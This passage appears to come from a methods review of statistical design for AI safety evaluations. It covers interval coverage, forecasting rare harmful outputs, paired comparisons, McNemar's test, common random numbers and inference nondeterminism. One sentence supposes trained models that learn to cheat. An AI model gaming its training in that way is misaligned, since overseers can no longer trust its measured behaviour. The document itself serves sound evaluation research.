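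In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated how often the usual interval fails. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated thousands of small tests from them, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones performed well even with very few questions.

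The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all success rates. The usual interval is much worse for rates near zero, which are common in safety tests. If the true violation rate is 1%, a test of 100 episodes finds no violations 37% of the time. The interval then shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate, so it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

When questions were clustered and there was little data, the corrected standard errors that Miller recommends were too small in the simulations, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals. But Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same assumptions that this model uses, which favours it. They also tried data that did not match the assumptions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The two papers' recommendations conflict less than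 they seem to, since Miller proposes tests of about 1,000 questions and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual method for tests with thousands.

### Failures too rare to observe

A company may need to know about failures that occur once in a million answers, but no ordinary test would reveal them. Researchers have proposed two ways to learn more from a limited number of prompts. Both replace the yes-or-no result for a prompt with the probability that it produces a harmful answer.

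Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. Even prompts that a model almost always refuses differ in how close they come to succeeding. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
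3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. The theory of extreme values suggests that this relationship is nearly straight for the highest scores.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 90,000.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

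A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a rare failure deserves attention, but it is too imprecise to show that one method has half the risk of another. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and they assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not hold when attackers adapt to the model. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easy to calculate but misses other harmful answers.

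*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, estimating how likely a given prompt is to produce harm. It uses importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to create a less safe version, which gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that version. They then correct for the change by weighting each answer by how much more or less likely the original model would be to produce it.

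Importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered version of the model, matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that the original model gives a harmful answer, whereas 500 ordinary answers would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time. The method works poorly if the altered model fails in different ways from the original, because the sample may then miss harmful answers that the original would give. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

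To compare two safety methods with either technique, a researcher would have to apply it to every run in both arms and analyse one estimate per run.

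## How pairing reduces variance and what it costs

If the two runs in each pair share enough of their random variation, a paired design could reduce the running example from 26 runs per arm to about 15 pairs. But a paired test has less information for estimating the spread, and with only three pairs this can outweigh the benefit.

### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose a and b are the measured violation rates of the two runs in a pair, and d = a − b.

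1. The variance of the difference is Var(d) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b). The covariance is positive if the two runs in a pair tend to be unusually safe or unusually unsafe together.
2. The covariance equals the pair correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. If both arms have variance σ², then Var(d) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).
3. The average of n such differences has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Without pairing, the variance is 2σ²/n.
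4. In the power formula, 2σ²(1 − ρ) therefore replaces 2σ², so the number of pairs needed is the unpaired number of runs per arm times (1 − ρ).

In the running example, a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 within pairs halves the variance of a difference from 50 to 25. The formula then gives 24.5 × 0.5 = 12.25, which rounds up to 13 pairs, though a t-test needs about 15. The formula gives 20 pairs when ρ = 0.2 and five when ρ = 0.8. A correlation of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

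Pairing helps less when one arm varies much more than the other. *Geographic pair-matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials*, a study of medical trials, gives the general formula for the reduction in required sample size as 2 Cov(a, b) divided by the sum of the two variances. If one method's runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the other's 8 points, and the correlation ρ is 0.5, pairing reduces the required number of runs by only 24%, because most of the variance comes from the more variable method and is not matched by variance in the other arm.

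The correlation ρ in these formulas is between measured rates, which include test noise. If the members of a pair share only training luck, their test noise is independent. In the running example, 16 of the 25 units of variance come from training, so ρ cannot exceed 16/25 = 0.64 even if the true rates within each pair are perfectly correlated. For ρ to reach 0.5, the true rates must have a correlation of 0.78.

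Longer tests help more in a paired design because pairing removes most of the training variance, and most of the remaining variance is test noise. Without pairing, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 episodes per run lowers the required number of runs per arm from 25 to 17. With pairing and a correlation of 0.78 between true rates, the same formula gives a drop from 13 pairs to 5.

### What the two arms can share

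Researchers can pair at several levels, and each removes a different part of the variance:

| What both arms share | Variance that can cancel | Variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts or episodes | Differences in difficulty between prompts | Sampling of answers and all between-run variance |
| Random events in the environment | Luck in the situations the agents meet | The agents' own random choices |
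| Starting checkpoint | Luck from earlier training | Luck from later training, and test noise |
| Training seed | Effects of initial weights and data order, if both methods respond to them similarly | Anything the methods respond to differently, and test noise |

Using the same prompts is the easiest of these, but it reduces only the within-run variance. Even if it removed all of that variance in the running example, the comparison would still need 16 runs per arm. If pairing removed all the between-run variance instead, 9 pairs would be enough.

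Sharing random events between methods, known as using common random numbers, can also affect the between-run variance if the events occur during training. A shared training seed may not produce any correlation, because two methods can quickly turn the same initial weights into very different models, so the correlation has to be measured.

A shared starting checkpoint has a more obvious effect, because both models start from the result of the same earlier training. Based on estimates by Chang and colleagues, starting both methods from the same pretrained model could remove up to about 63% of the variance between models trained with the same data recipe, if random variation in pretraining shifts both methods' results equally.

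Sellam and colleagues used this kind of pairing to study gender bias in models that identify whom a pronoun refers to. They trained each of their pretrained BERT models further on text with swapped gendered pronouns, then compared it with its earlier version. The original models differed in how biased they were, but the extra training reduced the bias for most of them. If the study had compared one group of original models with a separate group of retrained ones, the variation among the original models would have made the same change harder to detect.

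Using several starting checkpoints, with one pair or more from each, also keeps the result from depending on a single checkpoint.

### The lost degrees of freedom

A t-test estimates the spread from the data, and its *degrees of freedom* measure how much information goes into that estimate. An unpaired test with n runs per arm has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, because it uses 2n results and loses one degree for each arm's average. A paired test uses n differences and loses one degree for their average, so it has n − 1. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a larger critical t value, which is the multiplier used to calculate the confidence interval.

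Pairing narrows the interval only if the lower variance makes up for the larger multiplier:

1. The unpaired interval extends t₂ₙ₋₂ × √(2σ²/n) on either side of the estimate.
2. The paired interval extends tₙ₋₁ × √(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n).
3. The paired interval is narrower if √(1 − ρ) is less than t₂ₙ₋₂ / tₙ₋₁, which means that ρ must exceed 1 − (t₂ₙ₋₂ / tₙ₋₁)².

With three pairs, the critical values are 4.303 and 2.776, so ρ must exceed 1 − (2.776/4.303)² = 0.58. The threshold falls quickly as pairs are added:

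| Pairs | Critical t, paired | Critical t, unpaired | Pairing narrows the interval if ρ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.776 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3.182 | 2.447 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 2.306 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 2.101 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.093 | 2.024 | 0.06 |

In the running example with ρ = 0.5, pairing widens the interval from ±11.3 points to ±12.4 when there are three runs per arm. With five runs per arm, pairing narrows the interval from ±7.3 points to ±6.2, raises power from 20% to about 28%, and lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 10 points to 8.4. An experiment with five pairs would still usually miss the 4-point difference.

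The calculation is approximate because it assumes both tests estimate the standard deviation exactly. Small samples understate the standard deviation on average, more so with fewer degrees of freedom, so the average paired interval is slightly narrower than the calculation suggests. Correcting for this lowers the thresholds to about 0.53 with three pairs, 0.27 with five and 0.11 with ten.

Simulations of power give a similar picture. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated tests with two to five observations per group. The results for a single group also describe a paired test with ρ = 0.5, because the differences then have the same standard deviation as the individual measurements. For a true difference of two standard deviations, which would be 10 points in the running example, power was:

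| Pairs, or runs per arm | Paired, ρ = 0.5 | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 47.2% | 46.4% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 79.0% |

At this correlation, pairing reduced power with two pairs, barely changed it with three and increased it substantially with five. Reaching 80% power with three pairs required a correlation above 0.8, even for a difference this large.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they assign whole clinics or communities to a treatment. Martin, Diehr and colleagues concluded in *The effect of matching on the power of randomized community intervention studies* (1993) that with few communities, matching usually lowers power unless researchers match on something very strongly related to the outcome. Chondros, Ukoumunne and colleagues found a similar pattern in more recent simulations, reported in *When should matching be used in the design of cluster randomised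 trials?* With four pairs, matching generally produced wider intervals unless the correlation was about 0.5. With ten or more pairs, matching was usually the best design at correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 and made little difference at 0.1 or below.

A researcher with few pairs can also collect paired data and analyse them with an unpaired test. Diehr, Martin and colleagues (1993), in *Breaking the Matches in a Paired T-Test for Community Interventions*, found that this increases power when there are fewer than ten pairs and nobody knows which variables to match on. The unpaired test has more degrees of freedom, and a positive correlation within pairs only makes it conservative. In simulations by Chondros and colleagues, its 95% intervals contained the true value in 95.5% to 99.6% of trials when the correlation was 0.3 or 0.5. But if the correlation is negative, the unpaired test understates the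 error. Researchers also have to choose the test before they see the results, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value produces more false positives.

### Comparing two models question by question

The loss of degrees of freedom hardly matters when the pairs are prompts, because a test has hundreds or thousands of them. When two models are compared on the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference in their scores on each question. The variance of the estimated gap then falls by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' average scores on a question over many possible answers, and n is the number of questions. Pairing helps to the extent that the models tend to score low on the same questions.

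Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. It describes the resulting reduction in variance as "free", since the models have to answer the questions anyway. Researchers only need to keep each model's score on every question. A published average and error bar are not enough, because the covariance can't be calculated from them.

Miller's worked example contains an arithmetic error that understates the benefit of pairing. Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers, and states that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. Miller's formula actually gives a reduction of half, to 1/12. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power therefore takes about 727 questions rather than the 969 in the paper.

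### McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes

When each model either fails a prompt or passes it, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the discordant pairs, the prompts on which one model fails and the other does not. Suppose a researcher gives the same 400 prompts to one model from each method in the running example, and their violation rates are 12% and 8%:

| | B's model violates | B's model does not | Total |
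|---|---|---|---|
| A's model violates | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| A's model does not | 12 | 340 | 352 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The models behave alike on 360 prompts, which provide no evidence about which model is safer. If the models were equally safe, each of the other 40 prompts would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would then be 0.017, so the difference is significant. An unpaired test, which compares 48 violations in 400 with 32 in 400 as though the models had been given different prompts, gives p = 0.06.

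The counts also determine how many prompts a comparison needs. If 7% of all prompts cause only A's model to fail and 3% cause only B's to fail, the variance of a single difference is 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04² = 0.098. The test then needs about 480 shared prompts for 80% power, or about 880 per model if the two models answer different prompts. A significant result still applies only to these two models, not to the methods.

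The number of discordant pairs limits how small the test's p-value can be. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method solves eight that the old one fails and fails one that the old one solves. The p-value depends only on those nine problems and is 0.039. With five discordant pairs, even a 5–0 split gives p = 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, so a unanimous split needs at least six pairs to be significant at the 0.05 level.

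*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an AI judge with human judges on at most eight audio clips at a time. Unpaired intervals flagged seven of 48 comparisons as significant, but the paired McNemar's test confirmed only two, both with 8–0 splits. The paper sensibly treats the other five as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the judges agree.

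The same limit applies when the pairs are training runs. If a researcher trains five pairs of models and records only whether each learned to cheat, the exact test cannot reach significance, even if every model in one arm cheats and none in the other does.

A less strict version, the *mid-p* test, counts only half the probability of results exactly as extreme as the observed one. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer it to the exact test, which they consider too conservative. A 5–0 split has a mid-p value of 0.031, which is significant at the 5% level. But when two equally good methods differ on exactly five pairs, all five favor the same method 6.25% of the time, so the mid-p test can slightly exceed its stated false-positive rate.

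### How many prompts pairing saves

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing helps on real benchmarks by reanalysing results from a public leaderboard. The data gave 40 comparisons among five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and mathematics. To reach 80% power, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired one. This ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed the predicted 1/(1 − ρ), so the median corresponds to a correlation ρ of a little over 0.5.

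Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula for the number of questions is paired. The comparison is therefore between pairing and not pairing, rather than between two researchers' recommendations.

Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were "unresolved", meaning that the test had too few prompts for 80% power to detect a gap of the observed size. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, and all 23 gaps above 5 points were resolved. A ranking based on an unresolved gap may still be correct. Because Kotawala uses the observed gap as the effect to detect, "unresolved" means only that the gap is less than 2.8 standard errors from zero, while ordinary significance requires 1.96.

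On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 10,042 questions, two models' scores differed by 0.46 percentage points. Only the first model was right on 295 questions, and only the second was right on 249. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level under the large-sample version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not under the exact version (p = 0.054). A reliable test of a gap this small would need about 20,000 questions.

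Pairing does not solve the problem of related prompts. Kotawala also examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When the analysis treated the questions as independent, four of the nine gaps between models with neighbouring ranks were unresolved. Allowing for subjects raised this to six. The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 points, which would take about 430 questions to detect if the questions were independent, but about 13,600 after accounting for the difference being concentrated in certain subjects. A safety test built from a few attack templates could have the same weakness if one method resists particular templates much better than the other.

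Researchers who use a standard power calculator can also choose too small a sample for a paired test. They may multiply the calculator's unpaired sample size by (1 − ρ), which works only if that number includes the variance of both arms. In Kotawala's example, the models score 65% and 60% and the correlation is 0.3. The two-arm formula gives about 1,470 prompts per arm, and multiplying by 0.7 gives the correct paired sample size of 1,028. Three of the five formulas and calculators examined included the variance of only one arm and gave 736. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 515, about half the prompts needed. Kotawala does not establish how often published studies make this error.

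### The noise that pairing on prompts leaves

Two models that answer the same prompt still sample their answers separately. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which comes from sampling answers. Pairing reduces only the data noise, while averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise.

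Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that when each model answers each question once, the variance of the paired difference is, as a rule of thumb, about the same as the variance of one model's score. An unpaired difference has about twice that variance, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed. This agrees with Kotawala's median.

A simple statistical model explains the figure. Suppose both models have the same probability of answering any given question correctly, and this probability is close to 0 or 1 for most questions. Under the distribution that Wang fitted to the data, half the variance of a single answer comes from differences between questions and half from sampling, so even two identical models would have a correlation of only 0.5 between their answers.

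Reducing both kinds of noise helps much more than reducing either one. HumanEval is a coding test with 164 questions. For models that solve about half of them, Wang gives the smallest difference that would be significant:

| Analysis | One answer per question | Many answers, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang found a similar gain in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 problems, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero in a paired analysis. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. The prediction noise was about six times as large as the data noise, so pairing alone left most of the error.

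These results come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and Wang notes that other kinds of tests might behave differently. Safety tests could have less prediction noise if models almost always refuse most prompts. Averaging makes very small but consistent differences statistically significant, so researchers still have to decide how large a difference matters.

Neither technique accounts for differences between training runs. Wang also applied the paired analysis to models that differed only in their training seeds. The differences were significant more often than chance would explain on NQ, a test of factual questions, and less often on HellaSwag. The NQ result would be expected if some seeds produce better models than others.

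## Common random numbers: giving both methods the same random events

Using common random numbers means giving both arms of a comparison the same random draws. For example, two driving agents face the same traffic, so neither gets an easier test by chance. In the running example, sharing test episodes lowers the requirement from 25 runs per arm to about 20 pairs. But starting two programs from the same seed is often not enough to give them the same random events.

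### When shared draws reduce variance

Shared draws reduce variance if both systems respond to them in the same direction. Suppose a high draw means heavy traffic, and heavy traffic makes both agents crash more often. The argument for a single draw has three steps:

1. Let f(u) and g(u) be the two agents' results when the draw is u, and suppose that both increase with u.
2. Take two independent draws, u and v. If u is larger, neither f(u) − f(v) nor g(u) − g(v) can be negative. If v is larger, neither can be positive. Their product is therefore never negative.
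3. The average of this product equals 2 Cov(f, g), so the covariance can't be negative. The variance of the difference is then no higher than with separate draws.

This also holds for many independent draws, as long as each draw moves both methods' results in the same direction. If a draw moves them in opposite directions, sharing it can increase the variance of their difference.

In a realistic simulation, one event affects which events come next, so it is hard to tell how a draw affects the final result. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) proves that shared draws reduce variance if no event cancels another that is already scheduled and reordering the same events doesn't change which events can happen next. Under these conditions, lengthening a random duration never makes an event happen earlier. In a queue with one server, for instance,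 a customer leaves one service time after arriving or after the previous customer leaves, whichever is later. A longer service time can delay departures but never bring them forward, so two such queues respond to a shared draw in the same direction.

Glasserman and Yao also show that if matching events use the same draws, the variance of the difference approaches zero as the two systems become more alike. Similar systems therefore benefit most, which is useful because small differences otherwise take the most runs to detect.

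Few AI simulators satisfy these conditions exactly. For example, a crash that ends an episode cancels everything scheduled after it. Glasserman and Yao intend the conditions to serve as guidelines even when they are not fully met, and advise researchers to look at what happens when events change order.

### How shared draws can increase variance

Heidelberger and Iglehart (1978), in *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers*, measured how much sharing random draws reduces the variance of the difference between two systems, for several kinds of system. The reduction was 85% to 97% for queues with limited waiting room, but only 3% or 4% for inventory policies. They had expected a similar benefit for inventory policies because it seems fairer to test two policies against the same customers.

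Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, simulated a typical inventory model and found that shared draws made the two policies' results negatively correlated, which increased the variance of the difference.

Heidelberger and Iglehart's explanation for their own weak results shows how this can happen. Suppose one shop restocks to 10 units when its stock would fall below 6, and another restocks to 11 when its stock would fall below 5. The first has 6 units left and the second has 9. If customers want two units from each shop, the first restocks to 10 while the second drops to 7, so the same demand raises one stock and lowers the other.

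Agents that have learned different strategies could show the same pattern. A blocked road might send one driving agent onto a quiet detour and force another to change lanes in dense traffic, making the first safer and the second less safe. Researchers therefore have to measure the correlation, even when both agents face the same events.

### Why one shared seed is not enough

The simplest way to share random numbers is to start both simulations from the same seed. The random number generator then produces the same sequence in both arms, but each simulation uses the numbers in the order it needs them. A single extra draw in one arm shifts all the later ones:

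| Draw | Use in arm A | Use in arm B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Does car 1 change lanes? | Does car 1 change lanes? |
| 0.08 | Does a pedestrian step out? | Which action does the agent try? |
| 0.91 | Does car 2 brake? | Does a pedestrian step out? |
| 0.35 | Does car 3 turn? | Does car 2 brake? |

If the pedestrian steps out whenever the draw is below 0.1, the pedestrian steps out in arm A but not in arm B, even though both arms started from the same seed. Each arm's average is still correct because its draws are still random, but the correlation between the arms is lost, and the researcher may not notice.

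Patterson and colleagues use Puddle World, the navigation task from the earlier sections, to show how a single global seed fails. They recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that the environment's random sequence stays the same no matter how many random draws the agent uses to explore.

In *TANDEM* (2026), a study of teams of agents, the environment's seed depends only on the episode number and on which of 12 parallel copies of the environment is running, so every method trains on the same worlds, about 12,000 in total. The trained agents also face the same 100 new worlds in the final test. However, the study trains only one policy (a set of learned behaviours) per method, so its paired test compares those policies rather than the methods.

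Researchers also have to decide whether to use the same world for every pair. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft, uses five agent seeds and a single world. Every condition gets the same terrain, but the results might differ on other terrain. Using a new world for each pair would still give both methods in a pair the same terrain, and the result would depend less on one map.

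### Draws tied to events

Separate seeds protect the environment from the agent's draws but not from its actions. If one agent drives farther and meets an extra car, that car uses a draw from the environment's sequence and shifts the rest. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, solve this problem for simulations of disease by tying each draw to an event instead of to a position in a sequence. For a driving simulator, the method would work as follows:

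1. Give every random event a name that does not depend on what happened earlier, such as "episode 12, pedestrian 3, second 40".
2. Combine the name and the seed in a fixed formula that returns a number between 0 and 1. The numbers look random, but the same name and seed always give the same number.
3. Let the event happen if the number is below the event's probability.
4. Use the same seed in the other arm. An event with the same name gets the same number, however many draws came before it.

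Suppose the pedestrian has a 30% chance of stepping out in front of a slow car and a 20% chance in front of a fast one. If both arms use the same random number between 0 and 1, the pedestrian's behavior differs between a slow agent and a fast one only when that number falls between 0.2 and 0.3. Some events happen in only one arm, but they no longer affect the remaining draws.

Buffalo and colleagues also describe a placebo check, in which a simulated vaccine has no effect but the program still makes a random draw to decide whether it protects each person. The results should be identical to those without the vaccine. If they differ, the extra draws have changed which random numbers the other events receive. Someone comparing trained agents could run the same check by making one arm draw and discard an extra random number at every step. Identical results do not prove that every draw is aligned,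 because the check may miss some events.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues had already built a related system into a disease simulator, described in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). It has a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected. At every time step, each stream jumps to a fixed new position. Each simulated person has a numbered slot that determines which number in the stream they get. Newborns get their slots from a draw linked to a parent, because if slots were numbered in order of birth, one extra birth would change the random numbers given to everyone born later.

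In some applications, this system cut the number of simulations needed for a given standard error more than tenfold. A tenfold reduction corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 between paired results. Pairing will probably reduce the number of runs less in comparisons of trained agents, because two neural networks can react very differently to the same event, while two disease simulations with different vaccines still follow mostly the same rules.

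### Simulators that cannot repeat an episode

Some simulators do not let researchers control the random events. Tetteh and Fleming could not set the starting states in Bullet Safety-Gym, where a simulated car has to reach a goal among hazards. The two arms therefore faced different episodes, and the researchers tested each agent on 200 episodes instead of the 50 they used for driving. The driving simulator could change the traffic at every restart even when the scenario seed stayed the same, so they fixed the traffic and created a fresh simulator for every episode.

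Running more episodes is a good substitute for sharing them when episodes take little compute. The difference between two runs has less test noise with 200 separate episodes per run than with 50 shared episodes, unless the correlation between the two runs' noise on the shared episodes is above 0.75.

### Shared sampling noise in language models

Two language models can share the random draws that determine their answers. This reduces the noise from sampling, which remains when the models merely answer the same prompts. The usual technique is the Gumbel-max method:

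1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The program draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. The token with the highest total comes next. Each token wins with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it.
4. In a paired comparison, both models use the same Gumbel numbers at the same position in their answers.

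With shared noise, two models that assign the same probabilities choose the same token. Suppose instead that the probabilities differ: asked to answer a harmful request with a single "yes" or "no", method A's model says yes 12% of the time and method B's 8%. Their answers differ 18% of the time with separate noise but only 4% with shared noise, because A's model then says yes whenever B's does. Sharing the noise reduces the variance of the difference between their answers by 79%.

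In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science. They needed 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with separate noise to estimate the difference between the models equally precisely. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

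Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect the method to help when researchers compare fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, which is common in safety research. Long answers may reduce the benefit, because once two answers diverge, the same random numbers apply to different sentences and may no longer push both models towards similar outcomes. For one-word answers, researchers can often avoid sampling by reading the probabilities directly from the model.

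Sharing the noise takes no extra computing. PyTorch, a widely used software library, already samples tokens in an equivalent way by default, so researchers can give both models the same seed. They need to reset the seed for every prompt, because otherwise a longer answer from one model would shift the draws for the next prompt. The models must use the same set of tokens, and the evaluator needs access to their probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

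Shared noise does not change the expected difference between two violation rates, but it can change a ranking based on win rates. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, each with one preferred answer:

| Model | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
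|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Second | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Third | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The first model ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise. It also gives the preferred answer most often on average, 70% of the time compared with 69% and 69.5% for the other two, so the ranking with shared noise is more sensible here. The discrepancy arises only with three or more models, because with two models the gap between their win rates has the same expected value whether the noise is shared or separate.

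### When the same seed gives different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the same seed. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an important cause that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the calculations. The answer to a prompt may therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

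Rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses when two are almost tied. If rounding had a 0.1% chance of changing the choice at each token, about 39% of 500-token answers would diverge at some point. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that sampling at a temperature above zero does not hide the problem, because rounding also changes the probabilities from which the model samples.

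The size of these differences depends on hardware and settings. In experiments with greedy decoding, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using four processors instead of two generally made the probability of the top token less stable, while larger batches made it more stable. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 removed most of the instability.

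Researchers can also force the server to add numbers in the same order for every batch, but this is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which one request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch by 56%.

If a model's answers vary even when the random events are the same, pairing removes less noise, but the comparison is not necessarily biased. It can be biased if the two arms run on different hardware. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how AI agents maintain their memories, guards against this by running both arms of each pair on the same machine and changing machines between seeds. The seed fixes the events in the simulated world but not the models' sampling, so the study bases its claims on differences across seeds and never on a single run.

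Researchers can measure how much noise their equipment adds by running the same model in both arms with the same prompts and seeds. Any difference between the answers then comes from the equipment or from misaligned random draws.

### Shared episodes in the running example

In the running example, a run's measured violation rate has a variance of 25, of which 16 comes from training and 9 from testing the run on only 100 episodes. Suppose a researcher pairs the runs of methods A and B and gives both members of each pair the same 100 episodes, with new episodes for every pair. If the test noise within a pair has a correlation of 0.6:

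1. The covariance is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.
2. The variance of the difference falls from 2 × 25 = 50 to 2 × (25 − 5.4) = 39.2.
3. The pair correlation is 5.4/25, or about 0.22.
4. The power formula gives 7.84 × 39.2/16 = 19.2, or 20 pairs instead of 25 runs per arm.

A noise correlation of 0.6 is fairly high. If A's run fails in 12 of the 100 episodes and B's in 8, both must fail in about six of the same episodes, when chance alone would produce one. In the earlier example with 400 shared prompts, both models failed on 20 and the correlation was 0.46. With that correlation, the comparison would need 21 pairs. The correlation can't exceed about 0.8 at these violation rates, because A's run must fail in some episodes where B's does not. Even at 0.8, the comparison would need 18 pairs.

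Sharing episodes saves more when tests are short, because test noise then makes up more of the variance:

| Episodes per run | Runs per arm, separate episodes | Pairs, shared episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 104 | 51 |
| 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 17 |

With ten episodes per run, sharing them halves the number of training runs. With 1,000, it makes almost no difference.

### Sharing luck during training

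The variance from training is harder to remove. One approach is to use the same training seed in both arms, which *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examines in an economic simulation. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, tested common random numbers for a different purpose. Several attempts by the same model were given the same random events during training, to help the model learn rather than to make a comparison of two methods more precise.

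The experiment used group-relative reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. An attempt can score badly because the model made a mistake or because a tool happened to fail. Sakib gave all the attempts in a group the same schedule of random events by tying each random draw to an event, as Buffalo and colleagues propose. If the first request to a tool fails in one attempt, it fails in all of them. The model's own choices remain random.

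Sakib defines the *luck share* as the fraction of reward variance that comes from the schedule. It is an intraclass correlation with schedules as the clusters. Sakib estimated it by having the model attempt each task eight times under each of eight schedules.

If two attempts share a schedule, the variance of the difference in their rewards falls by the luck share. When a quarter of eligible tool calls failed, the luck share was 33% to 38% before training and 44% to 53% after it. Sharing the schedule would therefore remove about a third of this variance before training and about half after it.

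Sharing one schedule helps to compare a group's attempts with each other, but it makes their average reward a less precise measure of how well the model does overall, because all the attempts depend on the same luck. With a luck share of 35%, eight attempts under one schedule estimate the average only about as precisely as 2.3 independent attempts would.

### Three training seeds per design

To find out whether less noisy comparisons lead to better learning, Sakib trained a model with 2 billion parameters to handle office requests, such as cancelling orders, with 13 simulated tools. There were three training seeds for each design, and each run included 19,200 attempts. The table shows the results with tool failures. The last column gives the difference in average success over the course of training:

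| Seed | Final success, shared schedules | Final success, separate schedules | Difference | Difference over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4% | 61.4% | +4.0 points | +5.4 points |
| 1 | 64.1% | 63.1% | +1.0 points | −0.2 points |
| 2 | 71.0% | 60.8% | +10.2 points | +5.9 points |

Sakib's criterion, set in advance, was that success over training had to improve by at least 3 points on average and in all three pairs. Success improved by an average of 3.7 points (95% interval −0.4 to +7.8), but it declined slightly in one pair, so the result missed the criterion.

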